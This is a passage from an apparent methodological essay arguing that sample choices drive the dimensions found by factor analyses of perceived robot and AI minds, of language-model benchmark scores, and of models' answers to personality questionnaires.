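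Malle's existing data could separate these explanations. If the first group was split roughly equally among the four targets, about 150 people in it said what a home or military robot can do, nearly as many as said what they want one to do. Analyzing only those 150 would hold the targets constant and vary only the question. Malle reports that all five components have emerged in only one case so far, and until someone runs this analysis, I would not read them as the structure of how people see robots' minds.

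Malle then built a 20-item questionnaire from the capacities that worked well under both questions, with four items for each of the five components. HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)* lists the items. The four Reality Interaction items are communicating verbally, learning from instruction, seeing and hearing the world, and moving on one's own. These suit a home robot, but a text chatbot would score poorly on the last two however capable it was.

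### Two hundred and fifty-one robots

*What is Human-like?* (Phillips, Zhao, Malle and a colleague, 2018) introduced the ABOT (Anthropomorphic roBOT) database, a collection of images of real robots and the largest effort to sample robots more widely. The robots vary greatly in human-likeness. On a scale from 0 to 100, the small social robot Jibo scores 1.4 and the android Geminoid scores 92.6, according to Communications of the ACM.

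Malle argued that a single scale of this kind hides too much. Robohub's *What People See in a Robot* (2018), an abstract of one of Malle's talks, describes three dimensions of human-like appearance: body and manipulators (such as a torso, arms and legs), facial features (such as a head and eyes), and surface look (such as skin, eyelashes and apparent gender). The database has a fourth dimension, mechanical locomotion, which covers features such as wheels. Two robots can therefore be about equally human-like for different reasons, one because it has arms and the other because it has a face.

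These dimensions describe how robots look, and they don't show how many dimensions people use to judge robots' minds. To connect appearance with perceived minds, researchers at TU Berlin had 300 people rate the 251 robots then in the database, collecting 30 ratings of agency and 30 of experience for each robot. People generally saw more agency than experience. The robots' bodies, especially in combination with their faces, best predicted perceived agency, and a different set of features predicted perceived experience. These ratings are far better evidence about robots in general than ratings of one photograph of Kismet. But the researchers asked only about agency and experience, so they could not have found a third dimension.

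The database is also limited, as its name indicates, to anthropomorphic robots, so it provides little information about robot vacuum cleaners and none about software without a body. Zhejiang University's *ABOT 2.0* (2026) extends the collection to 300 robots and examines how a robot's appearance shapes beliefs about its social abilities, but it still covers only robots.

### Fourteen AI systems

Ladak and colleagues sampled more kinds of AI. Their 14 systems included chatbots, voice assistants, game-playing programs, robots and a self-driving Tesla. They avoided near-copies, choosing ChatGPT but not its competitors Claude and Gemini. They also included 12 other entities, such as a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult. Each of 975 Americans rated 13 of the 26 entities after seeing each one's name, a two-sentence description and one of three images. Which image they saw made almost no difference.

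On a scale from 0 to 100, the systems' average agency scores ranged from 21.85 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Average experience scores ranged from 4.86 for the vacuum cleaner Roomba to 16.87 for Jennie. Because the lowest agency score is higher than the highest experience score, all 14 systems scored higher on agency than on experience, as Gray found for Kismet.

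Gray's respondents gave Kismet more agency than a chimpanzee, whereas all 14 systems got much less agency than a chimpanzee and clearly less than an ant. An earlier study of eight systems, which Ladak and colleagues summarize, put all eight below a frog. The measures also differ, since Gray used pairwise comparisons on many capacities and Ladak and colleagues measured agency with just two questions, about planning and self-control. Still, I see little reason to keep repeating that people place robots between chimpanzees and children.

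Jennie came last on agency and first on experience, so a researcher who had picked Jennie to represent AI would have found a gap of 5 points between the two. The gap would have been more than 20 points with Cicero. The descriptions given to participants probably contributed to this difference. Participants read that Cicero can negotiate and deceive, and that Jennie offers emotional support and has realistic facial expressions. Many of them may have known nothing else about either system.

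In Gray's study, judgments of deserved punishment followed agency much more closely than experience. Among the 14 AI systems, however, ratings of agency and experience predicted ratings of moral responsibility about equally strongly. Cicero was rated highest in agency but fairly low in moral responsibility. The Tesla was rated highest in responsibility, at 54.58, perhaps because people can easily imagine a car killing someone.

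Ladak and colleagues tested a model with four separate factors: agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency (the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly). It fit better than models with one or two factors. But they had written two questions for each factor in advance, so the test mainly shows that the questions in each pair belong together. It could not have revealed a dimension they hadn't thought of.

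### What happens when the entity is a chatbot

Two recent studies used longer lists of capacities. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked about ChatGPT by name in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked about "LLMs", meaning large language models as a class, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. The table compares them with two of the studies above.

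| Study | What stood for AI | Capacities or questions | People | Dimensions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle, wanted capacities | A home or military robot | 42 | 159 | 5 (3 by parallel analysis) | 10.6% to 13.2% each |
| Ladak and colleagues | 14 named systems, with 12 other entities | 8 | 975 | 4, chosen in advance | Not applicable |
| Colombatto and colleagues | ChatGPT | 20 | 410 | 2 | 45.3%, 18.8% |
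| Chen and colleagues | "LLMs" | 40 | 470 | 3 | 26.4%, 14.6%, 4.8% |

The percentages in the last two rows are not directly comparable because Colombatto and colleagues used principal component analysis and Chen and colleagues used factor analysis.

Colombatto and colleagues called their two dimensions experience and intelligence. They had picked ten capacities for each from earlier work, so they treated the result as confirming that grouping. The experience items were all emotions or pleasures, such as hope, guilt and relief. Because the list did not include hunger, tiredness or pain, a separate body dimension could not have appeared.

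Chen and colleagues took 34 of their 40 capacities from Weisman's list and six from earlier work on ChatGPT. They chose three factors by testing how well different numbers of factors predicted held-out data, and named them emotional, cognitive and physiological. The physiological factor is weak, though it sounds like Weisman's body factor. Hardly anyone thinks a language model gets hungry, and the factor's items averaged 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, so at most about 12% of the answers can have been above the minimum. The few people who gave higher answers may have created most of the correlations among these items, much as rarely chosen insults formed a factor in Saucier's self-ratings.

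More surprisingly, the emotional factor included having intentions, free will, beliefs and thoughts, while the cognitive factor included reasoning, remembering, knowing and computing. Intentions are central to what most people mean by agency, but respondents who credited language models with intentions also tended to credit them with feelings.

Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, had analyzed the same ratings using Weisman's categories, which counted intentions and free will as body and doing computations as heart. Three quarters of the participants had watched a short video before answering, and one of the videos presented language models as companions. With Weisman's categories, the companion video raised ratings in general, and its effect did not reliably differ between body, heart and mind. With the categories from the new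 factor analysis, it raised emotional and cognitive ratings but not physiological ones. Weisman's categories, which were derived from ratings of a beetle, a robot and a stapler, were a poor guide to how people group the capacities of a chatbot.

### Does the name matter?

No one has asked randomly chosen groups to rate either "AI", "large language models", ChatGPT or one of several other named systems on the same long list of capacities. The two-factor and three-factor results above come from different lists as well as different names, so we can't tell from them whether the name changes the factor structure.

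*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports American surveys that asked separately about AIs, language models and ChatGPT. About 20% of respondents believed that at least some existing AI is sentient, and 10% believed that ChatGPT is. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, since anyone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient should also agree that some existing AI is. But the difference shows that the general question also picks up beliefs about systems other than ChatGPT.

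The way an AI is described can also change how strongly ratings of it correlate. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants thought about AI that was or was not autonomous or sentient. Correlations among measures of mind perception, perceived autonomy and perceived sentience ranged from .16 to .89. They were highest in the experiment that contrasted sentient with non-sentient AI, where perceived autonomy and perceived sentience correlated at .78. The mixing effect would produce this pattern if the sentient AI also seemed more autonomous. A researcher who pooled those answers might find one dimension of mind where a study of ChatGPT alone would find two.

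### Agency but not experience

The common claim that people grant AI agency but not experience combines two statements, that agency and experience are separate dimensions and that AI is rated higher on agency on average. Factor analysis can test only the first. When all participants rate the same chatbot, the analysis uses the differences between their answers, not the average answer. The same two dimensions could have appeared even if ChatGPT had scored 90 on happiness and 10 on memory.

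The evidence is good for the direction of the average gap between agency and experience. People rated Kismet, 14 varied systems and most of 251 robots higher on agency than on experience. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, ChatGPT averaged 59.39 out of 100 for intelligence and 12.25 for experience. I expect ratings of the next ordinary chatbot or robot to show a gap in the same direction.

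Whether people see AI as having agency depends on what the researcher counts as agency. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above animals on a factor called Thinking. Ladak and colleagues found that people rated ChatGPT as having less agency than an ant. Both results can be true if people think that ChatGPT knows a great deal but doesn't plan or control itself. "People see AI as intelligent" would describe most of the data better than "people see AI as an agent", especially since intentions and free will grouped with emotions.

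The other half of the claim depends on which systems researchers leave out. Ladak's participants rated Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, slightly higher on experience than ChatGPT. Most of them were probably not Replika users. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 79% had never heard of it. Colombatto and colleagues found that more frequent users of companion apps attributed more consciousness even to ChatGPT, while use of ordinary chatbots made no clear difference. A study in which regular users rate their own companion could find a much smaller gap between agency and experience.

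## Which benchmarks and models enter studies of AI capabilities

Studies of AI capabilities, which analyze language models' scores on benchmarks, differ in the number of dimensions they find about as much as the studies of perceived minds do. Some report one general capability, while others report three, five or eight.

### Three factors, one factor, eight factors

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) carried out what Kearns describes as the first factor analysis of this kind. They analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results, using maximum likelihood factor analysis with an oblique rotation. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, that explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. The factor model fit the data poorly, with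 a comparative fit index of 0.70, well below the usual minimum.

The language modeling factor shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Its four markers had loadings between 0.80 and 1.00. Three of them measure how well a model predicts the next word in ordinary text, such as tweets, and the fourth tests grammar. Most of the other tasks require an answer or a summary. This factor could hardly have appeared without several next-word tasks, and most later studies include none.

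A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024) reported a general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. As Kearns recounts, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard for open models, removed redundant ones, leaving 591, and used 12 benchmarks. They planned to fit separate factors for abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The factor model that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

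*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used the same extraction method, principal axis factoring, on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance.

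Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used principal component analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component accounted for about half the variance, and the second was on the borderline of what parallel analysis would keep.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Method | Factors or components | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Maximum likelihood factor analysis | 3 | 33%, 31%, 17% |
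| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% for the general factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | 5 | 72% of common variance for the largest |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Principal axis factoring | 8 | At least 85% together |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | Principal components | 1, and a borderline second | About 50% for the first |
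| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 1 | 75% |

The percentages in the last column don't all have the same denominator. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested models on eight tasks in Danish. They report in the abstract that one factor explains 95% of the variance, but the first principal component explained 75%. The 95% is probably a share of the variance that the tasks have in common. Kearns's 72% is also a share of common variance. The first eigenvalue in those data was 11.70 for 19 tasks, or 62% of the total variance.

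Studies differ in whether they find one factor or eight partly because they use different rules for counting and rotating factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1, up to 85% of the variance. In a random table with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 eigenvalues exceed 1, and the eighth largest is about 1.9, so this rule does little to exclude factors that arise by chance. Their factor for social and ethical judgment has no loading above 0.38 in absolute value, which is weak support for a separate skill. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, a stricter rule.

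Maimon and colleagues also used a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated, which spreads a general factor across all the others, as it did with the eight statements about smoking. There could therefore have been a large first component before rotation, even though they found eight skills. They say that eight is a useful level of detail for their tasks, not the only correct number.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) shows that the same dataset can support describing AI capabilities with one component or several. The first component explains almost 70% of the variance, which the researchers describe as consistent with one general ability. But parallel analysis allowed up to three components, and they used three for their predictions.

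### Small and large models in one sample

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The models in Burnell's sample ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,300. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so including such a wide range of sizes raises nearly all the correlations, just as combining children and adults in one sample did.

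Burnell and colleagues report that the logarithm of model size correlated 0.70 with the comprehension factor, 0.49 with language modeling and 0.51 with reasoning. Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, correlated 0.23 with comprehension, −0.50 with language modeling and 0.44 with reasoning. Eight of the 29 models had received it. One can use these figures to calculate how the three factors would correlate if size or instruction tuning were held constant.

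| Pair of factors | As reported | Size held constant | Instruction tuning held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and language modeling | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Language modeling and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.57 |

Among models of equal size, the three factors would be nearly unrelated, so the sample gives little evidence of a general factor apart from size. Instruction tuning, by contrast, made reasoning and language modeling look more separate than they are among tuned or untuned models alone, because tuned models were better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. These estimates are rough because the sample has only 29 models, but they suggest that Burnell could have found a stronger general factor by excluding the tuned models, or a weaker one by choosing models of similar size.

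Release dates can have the same effect as size. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer removed this trend, the first component still explained 77%.

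Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analyzed four of the benchmarks in each. The first component explained 79%, 92%, 80% and 64% of the variance in successive periods, and 93% across all 22 models with complete scores. The combined figure is higher than that for any single period, as expected from the mixing effect.

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% in the variance explained by the first component as a sign that the general factor is breaking up as companies build specialized reasoning models. But the last period contains only four models. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance by chance, so 64% is weak evidence for or against a general factor. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

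Arithmetic can explain the negative correlation that Krakauer took as evidence of specialization hidden beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24 among the remainders. The benchmarks had almost equal weights on that component, so each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero. If the remainders also vary about equally, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, whatever the models are like.

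Benchmarks in the same table may cover different ranges of models. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI can complete and has results for models from 2019 to 2025. Nearly any other benchmark will rank models released so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench only has results for models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

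### Separating size from capability

Kearns tried to build model size into the factor analysis. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly verbal and logical puzzles. Kearns first predicted each task score from size alone:

$$b_{ij} = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\log n_j-\beta_i)}}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the score of model $j$ on task $i$, and $n_j$ is the number of parameters in that model. The constant $c_i$ is the score from random guessing, $\beta_i$ sets the model size at which the task becomes manageable, and $\alpha_i$ sets how steeply scores rise around that size. Model size explained 12% of the variance for a puzzle about who is lying and 52% for a task about humorous changes to names.

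Subtracting these predictions lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. Size therefore contributes substantially to the general factor in these data, but most of the correlation remains after the subtraction.

Kearns then let size influence the capabilities, and let the capabilities influence the scores. For each model $j$, this can be written as

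$$b'_j = \Lambda f_j + e_j, \qquad f_j = w\log n_j + u_j$$

The list $b'_j$ contains the model's scores after a transformation that undoes the S-shaped curve. As before, $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, $f_j$ the capabilities and $e_j$ the part of each score that the capabilities leave unexplained. The list $w$ gives the effect of size on each capability, and $u_j$ gives how far the model is above or below what its size predicts. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of log size and $\Phi_u$ holds the covariances of $u$, the covariances of the tasks are

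$$\Sigma = \Lambda\left(\sigma^2ww^\top+\Phi_u\right)\Lambda^\top+\Psi$$

The term with $\sigma^2$ is the contribution of size, and it shrinks if the researcher samples models of similar size. $\Phi_u$ describes how capabilities vary together among models of the same size. A general capability that isn't just an effect of size would have to show up in $\Phi_u$.

Kearns compared four versions of the analysis, using raw or transformed scores, each with or without a size term. With raw scores and no size term, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. With transformed scores and the size term, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory.

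The other results don't support that explanation. With transformed scores but no size term, the three largest factors took 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same shares as with size included. Transforming the scores had therefore already split the dominant factor before Kearns added size. Adding size improved the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure that balances fit against complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). But including size should also improve the model if a real general capability grows with size.

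Size is also a poor substitute for the capabilities. Kearns held out one task at a time and predicted how the best-performing fifth of models would score on it. The average squared error was 3.56 when predicting from size alone and 1.16 when predicting from capabilities estimated on the other 18 tasks. In one typical run, the first principal component was clearly related to size, but size explained only 53% of its variance, so the general factor is not just a proxy for size.

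### Families of models

Kearns used the same leaderboard as Ilić and Gignac. Anyone could upload a model to it until submissions closed in March 2025, and many uploads were slightly retrained versions of the same few models. Kearns's 4,395 models had only 64 architectures. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each architecture is a family of the same size and that members of a family correlate 0.9 on every task. The formula for near-copies gives an effective sample of about 79 models. Random tables with 4,395 rows and 19 columns have a largest eigenvalue of about 1.1, while those with 79 rows have one of about 2. Parallel analysis suggested five factors for Kearns's raw scores, but some of the smaller ones might not exceed the eigenvalues from random tables with 79 rows.

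Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by removing more than four fifths of the models. Another method is to average the models in each family and repeat the analysis. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models from 23 families on tasks adapted from human cognitive tests, and found two dimensions both among the individual models and among the family averages. Duplicate models are therefore unlikely to have created the second dimension. The first component explained only 39% of the variance. It correlated 0.80 with log size across all models, and 0.84 within families with several members.

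Epoch AI's second component seems to depend more on particular model families. Tasks in which a model operates a computer or completes a long series of steps had positive weights, while vision and advanced mathematics had negative weights. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including three versions of GPT-4o. If the sample had included only one model from each company, the component might not have appeared.

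Filling in missing scores may also have made related models look more alike. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. A model without a score on a mathematics benchmark could therefore receive one based on its relatives' scores, even if it was unusually good or bad at mathematics. This method also tends to make the first component larger, because the filled-in scores fit the pattern in the rest of the table.

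### How benchmarks enter the table

Factor analysis needs scores for many models on the same tasks, so researchers tend to use benchmarks that many companies report. Haznitrama and colleagues used only benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models. Burnell and colleagues left out several HELM tasks because too many scores were missing. Epoch AI used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

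These filters are reasonable, but they select popular benchmarks, which companies work hard to improve on. If every company works on programming, mathematics and science at the same time, scores on all three will rise together even if progress in one doesn't improve the others. A test that few companies care about might show a different pattern but will rarely have enough scores to be included.

Benchmarks also overlap in content. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap supports a general factor, but a study with enough benchmarks of each kind could still find narrower factors. Correlations between Kearns's tasks varied much more. Two tasks that involve recalling attributes from a list correlated at 0.93, while judging whether sentences about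 sports are plausible correlated at only 0.11 with the puzzle about lying.

In Maimon's study, the long-document factor had eight strong markers, including two versions of the same question-answering test, HotpotQA, and two collections of news summaries. Many of the markers of general language understanding came from a single older collection, GLUE. The scoring may also have created some overlap, because one language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded all 19 tasks that required written answers. If it gave higher scores to a certain style, scores on those tasks could correlate.

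When Maimon and colleagues removed one task at a time, their eight factors rotated by at most 2.4 degrees. When they instead removed a random 30% of the models, every factor reappeared with a rotation below 14 degrees. This is good evidence that no single task or small group of models created the result. But removing one of the eight document tasks leaves seven others to define the factor they share. Removing all eight document tasks would test whether the other factors depend on them, and replacing them with new document tasks would test whether the shared factor extends beyond these eight.

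Maimon and colleagues also fitted the factors to 48 older models and used those factors to reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The average squared error was 0.10 for the older models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. They describe the skills as largely stable across generations, but an error three or four times as large seems a better reason to estimate the factors again than to call the skills stable, particularly since most users care about the newer models.

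Researchers can also remove narrower factors by averaging tasks before the analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026) combined the creativity scores of 83 models into six domain scores and found one factor that explained 81.5% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 4.89 out of 6). The factor explained 81.4% with one domain dropped and was stable across repeated samples of 60 models. But each model had only one score per domain, so the analysis could not find a factor specific to one domain, just as a single verbal test could not produce a verbal factor.

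The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement among Burnell, Ilić and Epoch AI to a lack of variety in the tests and models. A wider range of tests would help, because each ability needs several tests that measure it. The effect of a wider range of models is less certain because it depends on which models are added. More small and old models would enlarge the general factor, whereas more specialized models of similar size could reveal narrower factors.

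### Benchmarks at ceiling

A benchmark saturates when the best models answer almost every question correctly, so it no longer distinguishes among them. This form of range restriction weakens the benchmark's correlations with harder ones and can create a factor that doesn't reflect a separate ability.

Suppose that models differ in a single capability, spread evenly from 0 to 10. An easy benchmark's score rises steadily until capability reaches 5 and then stays at 100%. A hard benchmark's score stays at 0% until capability reaches 5 and then rises steadily to 100%. Although both scores depend on the same capability, they correlate at only 0.6. With three easy benchmarks and three hard ones, the first two eigenvalues are 4.8 and 1.2. A researcher would keep two factors and might name them "basic skills" and "advanced reasoning".

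If the same researcher had included only models with a capability above 5, the easy benchmarks would have had no variance, and after dropping them the researcher would have found one factor. So old benchmarks can add a factor in a sample that covers many generations but be useless in a sample of recent models.

Scores on Kearns's first factor begin to rise in small models, scores on the second in larger ones, and scores on the third mostly in the largest. Kearns interprets the factors as simple parsing and counting, reasoning with some intuition about meaning, and reasoning in many steps, but they could also be groups of easy, medium and hard tasks. Transforming the scores should reduce the effect of difficulty, since it undoes the curve in how scores rise, but it also exaggerates small differences near the level of guessing and near 100%, where scores are least informative. Comparing tasks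 of equal difficulty but different content would better distinguish the two explanations.

Saturation also limits how long a result stays relevant. Krakauer estimated that the best scores were leveling off at about 94% on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU and 92% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which places models from different periods on the same scale even when no single benchmark can distinguish among all of them. Because the index assumes one underlying capability, it cannot be used as evidence that only one exists.

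### A common cause or a product of the sample

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor, either of which would produce roughly the same table of benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

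Krakauer notes that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce a general factor even without a general ability. If each test draws equally on its own random 80% of thousands of unrelated small abilities, any two tests will correlate about 0.8, and factor analysis will give one large factor. Benchmarks that all require reading instructions, following a format and recalling facts may overlap in this way.

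*AI Cartography* (2026) gives equations for two extreme models, one with a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark and one with a single factor behind every question. The correlations among benchmarks rule out complete independence but don't establish a single cause, because Thomson's overlapping abilities would also fit the single-factor model.

A better comparison would use models of the same size and age that had received similar amounts of training. If a general capability is a common cause, a large first component should remain among these models. The 77% that remained after Krakauer removed the time trend and the 49% that remained after Kearns removed size both suggest a common cause. But neither analysis accounts for how much a company spent on data and training. A well-funded company can improve many independent abilities at once, so some of the remaining correlation may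 reflect budgets.

Another way to test for a common cause is to use tasks that companies had no particular reason to train their models on. If there is a common cause, these tasks should load on the general factor about as strongly as popular benchmarks do. Haznitrama and colleagues tried three tests adapted from neuropsychology: pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens and a card-sorting game. Across ten models, the combined score correlated 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But the image version of the pattern puzzles correlated only 0.09 with that average. In *CogBattery*, working-memory tasks correlated 0.08 with each other in models and 0.32 in humans, and the researchers ruled out unreliable scores as the cause.

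These results favor a mix of the two explanations. Models that do well on standard benchmarks often do well on unfamiliar tests too, which would be surprising if every gain required separate work. But the general factor is weaker when the tests are less like the standard ones, so a figure such as 75% depends heavily on which benchmarks a study includes. Epoch AI adds that it's hard to know which tasks are unfamiliar, because companies don't disclose all their training data.

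The most direct test would be for a company to train one model intensively on, say, programming, then compare it with its earlier version on a wide range of other tasks. The other scores should rise roughly in proportion to their loadings on the general factor in a deep world, and stay about the same or fall in a contingent world. Because both versions would have the same size and early training, the comparison would avoid the main problems of studies that compare finished models from different companies.

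## How question wording and format shape traits found by questionnaire

Personality questionnaires ask how much a respondent agrees with statements such as "I worry about things". Unlike benchmark questions, these have no right answers. When researchers factor-analyze language models' answers, the traits they find depend on the topics of the statements, which way each one is worded, and whether the models rate their agreement or choose between concrete responses.

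### Human questionnaires and the invariance test

Researchers began with questionnaires that psychologists had written for people, mostly to measure the Big Five. Comparing the scores of people and models requires measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to a factor in the same way in both groups. As Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, this means that

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

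where $F$ is the distribution of the answers $X$, $\xi$ (xi) is the respondent's level of the trait, and $g$ is the group. Two respondents who are equally extraverted should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whether they are people or models.

To test for invariance, the researcher first fits the intended factor model to each group separately, with every item loading only on its own trait. If the model fits both groups, the researcher requires the loadings to be equal across groups, then the average answers at a given trait level, and finally the unique variances. If a requirement makes the fit clearly worse, that form of invariance fails.

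Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times, with a different persona each time, such as a vegan with a marketing job. Without personas or other variation in the prompt, the models gave the same answer to most items every time. The items form five clear groups in human data, but they did not in the data from any of the three models.

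The fit statistics alone are less decisive. When one factor had to explain all the items for a trait, the average comparative fit index was 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4, both below the usual standard. When the researchers split each trait into the three narrower parts that the questionnaire was designed to measure, the index rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave a 60-item test of six traits to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. People's answers roughly followed the intended traits. One model's answers varied too little to analyze. For the other two, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which describe the opposite of the trait they measure, such as "I rarely express my opinions in group meetings" for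 extraversion. Researchers flip the scores of these items before the analysis. Because the items in this factor cover several different traits, the factor reflects how the statements are worded.

The rows of Peereboom's tables were repeated answers from a single model, with random variation in the output, and the rows of Sühr's were personas, so neither study compared models with one another. The Big Five describe how people differ from one another, but 400 answers from GPT-4 are more like 400 interviews with the same person. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a model can represent a population. Later studies have treated each model as one respondent, which is closer to how psychologists study people.

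### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Reverse-keyed items can show whether a respondent agrees with statements regardless of their content. On another Big Five questionnaire, Sühr and colleagues flipped the reverse-keyed scores and subtracted their average from the average for the forward-keyed items. The difference should be about zero, as it was in a sample of more than a million people. On the five-point scale, it was 0.6 for GPT-4, higher than for 89% of people, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

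Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used the same idea to study differences between models. They describe respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ (theta) is the trait, and $k_j$ is 1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The bias $b_i$ is the respondent's tendency toward one end of the scale whatever the statement, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A higher trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed items, while the bias moves both in the same direction. Across respondents, the covariance between the two averages is therefore

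$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R_f, \bar R_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

Respondents differ mainly in the trait if the correlation is negative, and mainly in bias if it is positive. If $\rho$ is the correlation, bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the stable differences between respondents.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people, which puts the share due to bias at 9%, and 0.68 among models, which puts it at 84%. Across all five traits, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

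A high share of bias can still produce a scale that looks reliable. Psychologists usually measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which for $k$ standardized items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

Suppose a scale has ten items and stable differences between respondents account for 60% of each item's variance. Two items keyed in the same direction correlate 0.60. After the researcher flips the reverse-keyed scores, two items keyed in opposite directions correlate 0.60 × (the trait's share of the stable differences − the bias's share). The table gives alpha for a bias share of 85%, as in models, and 12%, as in people.

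| Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Alpha with 85% bias | Alpha with 12% bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

If a questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, the two kinds of respondent are indistinguishable. With five forward-keyed items, five reverse-keyed items and 85% bias, the first two eigenvalues are 5.5 and 1.3. The larger component contrasts forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items, much like the first factor in Peereboom's GPT data.

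Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. Among models, the average correlation between items was about 0.61 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items and close to zero on balanced ones. The average correlation between items fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 among models and −0.41 among people. Behavioral tasks had the same problem. A model that tends to choose the option labeled "B" will appear to prefer risk if the riskier lottery always has that label.

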